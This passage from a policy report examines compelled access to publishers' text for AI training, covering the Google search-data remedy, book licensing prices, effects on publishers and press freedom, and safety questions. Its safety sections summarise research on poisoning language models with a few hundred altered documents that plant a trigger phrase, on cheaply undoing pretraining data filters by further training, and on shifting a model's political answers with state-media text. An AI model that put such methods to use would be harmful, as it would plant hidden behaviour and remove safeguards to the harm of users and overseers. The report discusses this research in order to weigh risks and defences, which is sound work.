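Officials who choose the recipients will also attract lobbying. Shimel notes that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. He says there is no evidence that any contribution bought the Justice Department's support for OpenAI. But if officials were handing out a valuable corpus, such donations would raise doubts about every award. In the EU, giving selected companies a corpus below market value might count as state aid, which generally needs the European Commission's approval.

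| Who is affected | Free training for all | Paid licence for all | Corpus for selected developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Keep the text they have and can outbid others for archives | Can afford flat fees; pay most under a revenue royalty | Gain if selected |
| Start-ups | Avoid fees and many lawsuits, but still need copies | Suffer from flat fees; pay little under a revenue royalty | Gain if selected; otherwise face a subsidised rival |
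| Open-model developers | Pay nothing, but risk claims over memorised text | Pay little without revenue, unless the law charges for training runs | Gain if the state lets them release their models |
| Foreign firms | Gain as much as domestic firms if they train in the country | Pay if the law covers models sold there | Probably excluded |

### The order to share Google's search data

An American antitrust case provides a precedent for making a company share data with AI developers. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act by using exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in general search and search text advertising. These agreements brought Google far more searches than its rivals received. Google used data from these searches to improve its search engine, which attracted still more users.

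In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta based the remedy on the rule that courts must deny a monopolist the "fruits" of its violation, which included Google's advantage in data. He included AI chatbots in the remedy because they answer many of the questions people put to search engines, and he did not want Google to extend its dominance to chatbots.

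The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give qualified competitors information about every page in its web search index, including the page's address, when Google first found it and last visited it, and a spam score. Google must also share, at least twice, the data about users' searches that it used to build certain ranking models. Competitors pay only the extra cost to Google of supplying the data.

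Google does not have to disclose its algorithms, and the data-sharing provisions are not intended to transfer anyone else's intellectual property. An AI developer could therefore learn where a newspaper's articles are online, but it would not receive the articles or permission to train on them.

Mehta added safeguards because even anonymised searches can reveal sensitive information. Before Google shares users' data, the federal and state governments that sued must consult a committee of five technical experts and decide how to protect privacy. Each recipient must accept security audits, show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to American national security. It must qualify again every year because Mehta feared that a company might abandon its plans and misuse the data. A licence restricts the data to search, search advertising and AI products, and recipients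 need permission to sell or share it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) also limits Google's access to the business plans that rivals submit.

A state could use similar rules for a national corpus, with published criteria for choosing developers and regular checks on what they do with the text. Mehta required Google to let rivals show its search results for a limited time, but refused to make it supply them at marginal cost because that could drive out other suppliers and discourage new ones. A state that sold newspaper text at the cost of copying it could do similar damage to the market for licensed text.

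The legal basis is much less useful to a state. Mehta could order Google to share data because Google had broken the law, and when there was doubt about the remedy, he ruled against Google. The reluctant newspaper has broken no law by refusing to sell its archive, which it built by paying journalists. The case would be a better precedent for making an AI company share its training corpus if a court found it had illegally monopolised its market. Even then, the companies that received the corpus would need their own right to copy the works in it.

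It is also too early to tell whether the remedy helps competition. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend it during Google's appeal because data sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival receives access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

Google argues that the data-sharing order is "legally impermissible", according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The government has also appealed, objecting to Judge Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked the appeals court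 to hear arguments as soon as 9 December.

The European Commission has also ordered Google to share search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act. That law imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring proof of an illegal monopoly, so it is closer to the general power that a state would want over publishers. Google is appealing this order too, objecting that it would have to share people's private searches without sufficient anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

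### The price of a book

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. It covers roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to Shimel, Anthropic said that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had submitted claims.

Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries and kept them, so the figure is not a price for training on a book. The settlement did not change Alsup's ruling on training or give Anthropic a licence for future training.

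Baker puts an author's loss from one pirated download at roughly $2. The settlement paid about 1,500 times that, largely because of American statutory damages. The settlement reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial and Baker's figure reflects only a lost sale, so neither amount is the price of permission to train.

A voluntary training licence is better evidence. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence to an AI company, and the publisher would receive the same amount. Authors could refuse. The table applies each price to 500,000 books.

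| Measure | Per book | 500,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's estimate of an author's lost royalty | $2 | $1 million |
| Usual minimum statutory damages | $750 | $375 million |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Maximum statutory damages | $150,000 | $75 billion |

The HarperCollins price is probably higher than what a state would have to pay per book for a whole library, because the deal covered selected books and a buyer of half a million books would expect a discount. But Baker's figure is clearly too low for books whose owners can sell a training licence. A library of a million books would cost $2 million at Baker's price and $5 billion at HarperCollins's.

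Prices for other kinds of text are harder to compare because publishers rarely disclose what a deal includes. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis was set to make £58 million from AI in 2024, according to a trade-press report cited by the Authors Guild. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, but it also lets ChatGPT display current news. Norway pays roughly $5 million a year for most of its newspapers, but this excludes their latest articles, and Norwegian has far fewer speakers than English. Norway's price is probably a better guide for a state that only wants to train a model.

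### Effects on readers, authors and publishers

The best-measured effect is on visits to websites. In a July 2025 study that Shimel cites, the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. When a summary appeared, they clicked a source link inside it in only 1% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them more often for questions that people can answer without opening a page.

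These figures cast doubt on the Justice Department's prediction that language models will help small publishers by directing readers to dissenting sources. They are weaker evidence about compelled training, because Google's summaries draw on current web pages, while a model trained on old newspapers may take few readers from today's news. A state chatbot that could also search current articles would threaten publishers more.

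Authors' low incomes are also documented, but AI is not an established cause. The Authors Guild reports that full-time professional writers earn a median of $20,000 a year from all writing-related work, which it says is 42% less than a decade earlier. The income figure comes from a 2023 survey, which was too early to capture much of the effect of chatbots.

The Guild predicts that unlicensed training will drive many writers into other jobs and force publishers to offer fewer kinds of books. Nobody appears to have measured such an effect. Copying an existing book cannot change its author's decision to write it, but authors may write less if they expect machines to compete with them. Payment could reduce this effect, depending on the amount. Another $2,500 for a book would matter to a writer who earns $20,000 a year, but $2 would not.

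Publishers would probably also put more of their work behind paywalls. If developers may train on open pages for free but have to buy access to paywalled ones, publishers have a good reason to add paywalls. Measured growth in crawler blocking points in this direction, but a further rise in paywalls is a prediction. The internet company Cloudflare now sells a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page. Readers who cannot afford subscriptions would lose access to news, even though publishers were trying to keep out crawlers.

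A duty to deliver copies to the state would reduce this incentive, because the national program would get the material even if it were behind a paywall. But publishers might then choose not to publish their most valuable material, such as specialist databases, and supply it only under confidential contracts.

Compulsion would also change who has bargaining power. A large newspaper could no longer refuse a deal, while a small publisher that no developer has approached would lose little and might gain a royalty. The Authors Guild wants creators to bargain together voluntarily and has proposed legislation to make clear that American antitrust law allows it. Collective bargaining could help small publishers, but only if developers need their permission. If training were free, a collective organisation could sell access to files but could not charge for training.

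Rights holders also need to know who has used their work. Two bills in Congress would help, though neither has passed. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their works, if they had good reason to suspect it. The CLEAR Act would make developers list copyrighted training material in a public database.

### Royalties and press freedom

A state that sets newspapers' royalties could use them to influence coverage. A threat to cut the royalty would have little effect if it provided 1% of a newspaper's revenue, but if it provided 30%, editors might hesitate to publish a damaging story about the minister in charge just before a rate review. This is a prediction, and there seems to be no documented case involving AI royalties.

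But American officials and commentators have already mixed the two issues. The Justice Department objected to fees partly because they would benefit "old mainstream media". Baker said that giving money to the New York Times and Disney would not appeal to Trump's supporters, many of whom might be pleased if the president ended the companies' lawsuits. A government that dislikes particular newspapers might look for a royalty formula that pays them less.

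Javanshir and colleagues would have an independent trust control the money, with a legal duty to rights holders. Small creators would have reserved places among the trustees, a separate body would audit developers, and both creators and developers could appeal decisions. This would make it harder for a minister to punish one newspaper. But the trustees could choose between paying rights holders individually and funding the creative industries collectively, so publishers would still have to lobby them. A formula fixed in law for several years would leave less room for favouritism but adapt more slowly if the value of the text changed.

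## What compelled access would mean for safety

A government that assembles a training corpus can record where each text came from, let outsiders inspect the collection, and leave out material that could help someone make a weapon. But it also creates a large store of sensitive research and gains a way to shape what people learn about politics from its models.

### Documented sources and outside audit

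Buyers of a commercial model usually cannot find out what its developer trained it on. Staff at the Dutch defence ministry summarise documents and draft text and code with a chatbot that runs on GPT-OSS 120B, a model OpenAI lets others download. OpenAI does not specify the model's training sources, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *DefGPT*. The ministry can keep its own documents off the internet, but it cannot check the training text for propaganda or sabotage.

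GPT-NL, the Dutch national model, is more open. Its developers trained it partly on decades of newspaper archives, under a licence from the publishers. They planned to publish metadata describing the sources for copyrighted works and the full text of everything else, according to *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report by TNO, one of the institutes behind the project.

Metadata can show an auditor that a model learned from a particular newspaper, but not whether someone altered an article. The auditor has to search the text to find that out. For copyrighted works, a library would have to let auditors in or run their searches for them. A law that makes publishers deliver their works does not guarantee either arrangement. If an intelligence agency held the corpus, almost nobody outside the agency could inspect it.

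### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The best evidence that a curated corpus can make models safer comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. It covers models with downloadable weights, which anyone can train further. Developers usually make such models safer after pre-training, for example by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. A few hundred steps of further training can undo this, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. The study tested whether keeping that knowledge out from the start works better.

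The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software searched every document for keywords taken from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two of these keywords, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish sensitive biology from ordinary biology. It removed only about 5% of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

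The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, and did not test whether a model could help anyone make a weapon. The questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of sensitive biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

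However, the filtered models could still use sensitive information in the prompt. If a national program's chatbot searches a library's archive, it puts the articles it finds into the prompt, so a state that removed hazardous papers from the training text but left them in the search index would lose much of the benefit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, applied after training, reduced this problem, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with access to the relevant papers.

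Filtering also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents.

### Later work on filtering

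Anthropic tried a similar approach, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this reduced harmful capabilities but did not eliminate them. Accuracy on a test of those capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful abilities were preserved.

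A filter can remove single passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving the rest of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. The effect grew with the size of the model, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. If the method also works for real hazards, a library could keep most of a journal and remove only the worrying passages.

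With another technique, developers don't have to choose between a safe model and a knowledgeable one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to confine sensitive knowledge to separate parts of a model during training, so they can later include or omit those parts. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, the technique worked about as well as filtering, and much better when only some of the sensitive text had been labelled. A national laboratory could give vetted virologists the full model and publish a version without the sensitive parts.

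### What a complete archive would add to the danger

Anyone who has the text filtered out of a model's training data can cheaply undo the filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. They also trained models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text, leaving out the proteins of viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viruses. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

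O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost their makers more than $200,000. A state that compels delivery of every scientific journal and then filters them would assemble such a dataset as a by-product. The rejected documents would form a sorted collection of the most sensitive published biology, small enough to fit on a memory stick. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but withheld the documents it removed, and a national library should probably do the same.

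It is unclear how much an archive would help an attacker. The papers are already published, and a trained specialist with a university login can read most of them. An archive would save the work of finding and sorting them, which would matter more to someone without that training. A library could reduce the risk by deleting the filter's output instead of storing it, since the original papers would remain in its ordinary collection.

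### Altered documents

Another weakness of a shared corpus is that everyone who trains on it also trains on any text that an attacker has tampered with. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few hundred altered documents were enough to poison models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, however large the corpus. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large corpora safer.

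In the main experiments, the altered documents taught the models to produce gibberish when they saw a particular phrase, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that it is harder for attackers to get a document into a corpus than to write it.

This gives edited publications an advantage over the open web. Anyone can put up a web page, but an attacker would have to get past a newspaper's editors or break into its systems. Legal deposit also covers self-published books, though, and libraries harvest websites in bulk, so the advantage doesn't extend to everything they hold. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research program, recommends that organisations check where their data come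 from and keep checking them. A national library is well placed to do this because it can compare a digital file with the printed issue.

An undetected alteration to a central corpus would reach every model trained on it, but one team of inspectors could also protect all of those models. Which effect is larger depends on how good the inspectors are, and nobody appears to have compared a central corpus with separate ones.

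### How state media change a model's answers

Governments can influence models by publishing large amounts of text, without tampering with anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this in six connected studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for text that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached as much as 24%. Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so the team gave the developers' models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests they had trained on the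 same material.

To test cause and effect, the researchers then continued training Llama 2, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

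The evidence for commercial models is less direct. The team asked the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, and nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour the government more in the national language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and citizens who censor themselves online could produce some of the same pattern. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a repeat with a newer model, GPT-5.5, that found a clear pattern of the same kind across 38 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that current models complete state-media phrases much more often than the older ones did.

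Publishers' opt-outs may be making this worse. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-owned and public media in FineWeb, a widely used open web corpus. They separated independent outlets, such as the BBC, from those whose content the state controls. Controlled outlets' share of the English pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the jump after mid-2024 came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. The exact figures depend on how the outlets are classified. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State and public media together made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but their share is far larger in some smaller languages.

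| Language | Share of web pages from state and public media | Part of that from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

These findings support compelled access in a country with a free press, where a corpus of all newspapers would restore the independent reporting that crawlers can no longer reach. Buying a licence, as Norway did, would have the same effect. In a country where the government controls the newspapers, compelling them to contribute would only add more of the government's views.

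### Who decides what to leave out

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods researchers developed to make AI safe are also useful to censors. For example, software that removes dangerous biology from training data can also remove political dissent. They cite reports that Chinese companies filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords, and that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how China also controls answers directly by requiring companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

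Developers in democratic countries also make political choices about data. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that they were also wary of ordinary Russian web pages on some topics, because Russian law suppresses opposing views. This precaution is reasonable, but filtering cannot supply the articles that nobody was allowed to publish.

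A state that filters a compelled corpus should therefore publish its criteria and let an independent reviewer check what it removed. The reviewer would need security clearance to check hazardous science. There is no such reason for secrecy about political exclusions, and a government that hid them would deserve suspicion.

### From language programs to military and police use

There appears to be no public record of a defence body training a model on works that a state compelled publishers to supply. Since armed forces seldom disclose their training data, this is weak evidence that none has done so. The Dutch defence ministry has not needed to, because it uses OpenAI's model without further training and connects it to internal documents.

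Ukraine comes closest to pooling published works for a model with military uses. Its national model, Siaivo, will support public services, education, defence and other sectors, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo* (2026). The OECD's entry on the project lists support for military technologies among its aims. More than 90 government institutions are supplying material, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine collects materials from more than 90 government agencies*, and dev.ua reports that over 50 partners, including media, universities and libraries, have contributed. These contributions seem to be voluntary, since the ministry has invited people to donate text, and it announced the military purpose publicly.

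In the Netherlands, a model trained on licensed newspapers is already being adapted for criminal investigations. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a partner in GPT-NL, is training the model further on forensic data to see whether it classifies evidence better than the institute's current models. TNO also lists the security sector among the first customers and is testing the model for its own confidential work. The publishers agreed to the training and receive payment, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. They could also have known about the security uses, because IO+'s *GPT-NL in the making* described them in January 2025 and included wiretaps among the documents the model could help search. A publisher compelled to provide its text could not refuse after learning of such a use.

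Access granted for language or research could pass to the military in several ways. A defence ministry might ask the library for the corpus, or hire the university that trained the civilian model. If the model's weights are public, the ministry can download them. The restrictions on Norway's models mainly protect newspapers and personal data, so they would probably not stop an army from using one.

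### Purpose limits and oversight

A purpose limit is easiest to enforce on the corpus, because anyone who wants the text has to ask the institution that holds it. The law that compels delivery could list the permitted uses and bar the library from giving the text to military, police or intelligence bodies without separate authority from parliament. If the text never leaves the library, as in Sweden, an agency cannot reuse an old copy without the library knowing. The library could log each training run, and an independent inspector could compare the logs with the permitted purposes and publish the results. The inspector should also check whether each use is necessary. The judges who approve less private datasets for British intelligence agencies do not check this.

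The law would also need a remedy for misuse. Deleting the text would achieve little if the agency could keep a model trained on it, so a court should be able to order the agency to delete the model too. This is feasible if the model is only on government computers, but nobody can recall every copy once the public has downloaded the weights. A state that wants to enforce its purpose limits therefore cannot publish its models freely, and start-ups and outside researchers would lose much of the benefit.

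Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation when the user is the state. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, American officials were developing procurement rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for any lawful government use, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Under such rules, a company that had promised publishers to keep their articles out of military systems could not sell the government a model trained on them without breaking that promise.

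### Competition between states

If one government seized its publishers' archives to keep up with a rival, other governments might feel pressure to do the same, and to skip filtering and audits to save time. This is plausible, but no study appears to have measured it. The archives would probably give a leading country little advantage, because its developers already have so much text. The political effect might be larger, since rivals would see a public seizure for military AI as a sign that the government considered itself in a race.

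Compelled access would affect smaller countries mainly by helping them build their own models. Ukraine wants to control its data and to have AI services that do not depend on foreign infrastructure, according to Digital State UA. It has only partly achieved this so far. It is building on Google's Gemma and planned to use Google's computers for the initial training before moving to local ones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025). More national models would also give researchers more to study, particularly if the developers documented the training data. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered models, which required training both, and few universities can afford to do that.

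The case for helping more countries build models is therefore somewhat stronger than the case that compelled access would fuel an arms race, although both rest mostly on inference. But each additional developer that releases its weights has to filter its training data well, because someone looking for dangerous knowledge can choose the least careful country's model. National libraries could share filters and test results without sharing copyrighted text. Filtering took little compute in the Deep Ignorance experiments, which suggests that even a small program could do it.
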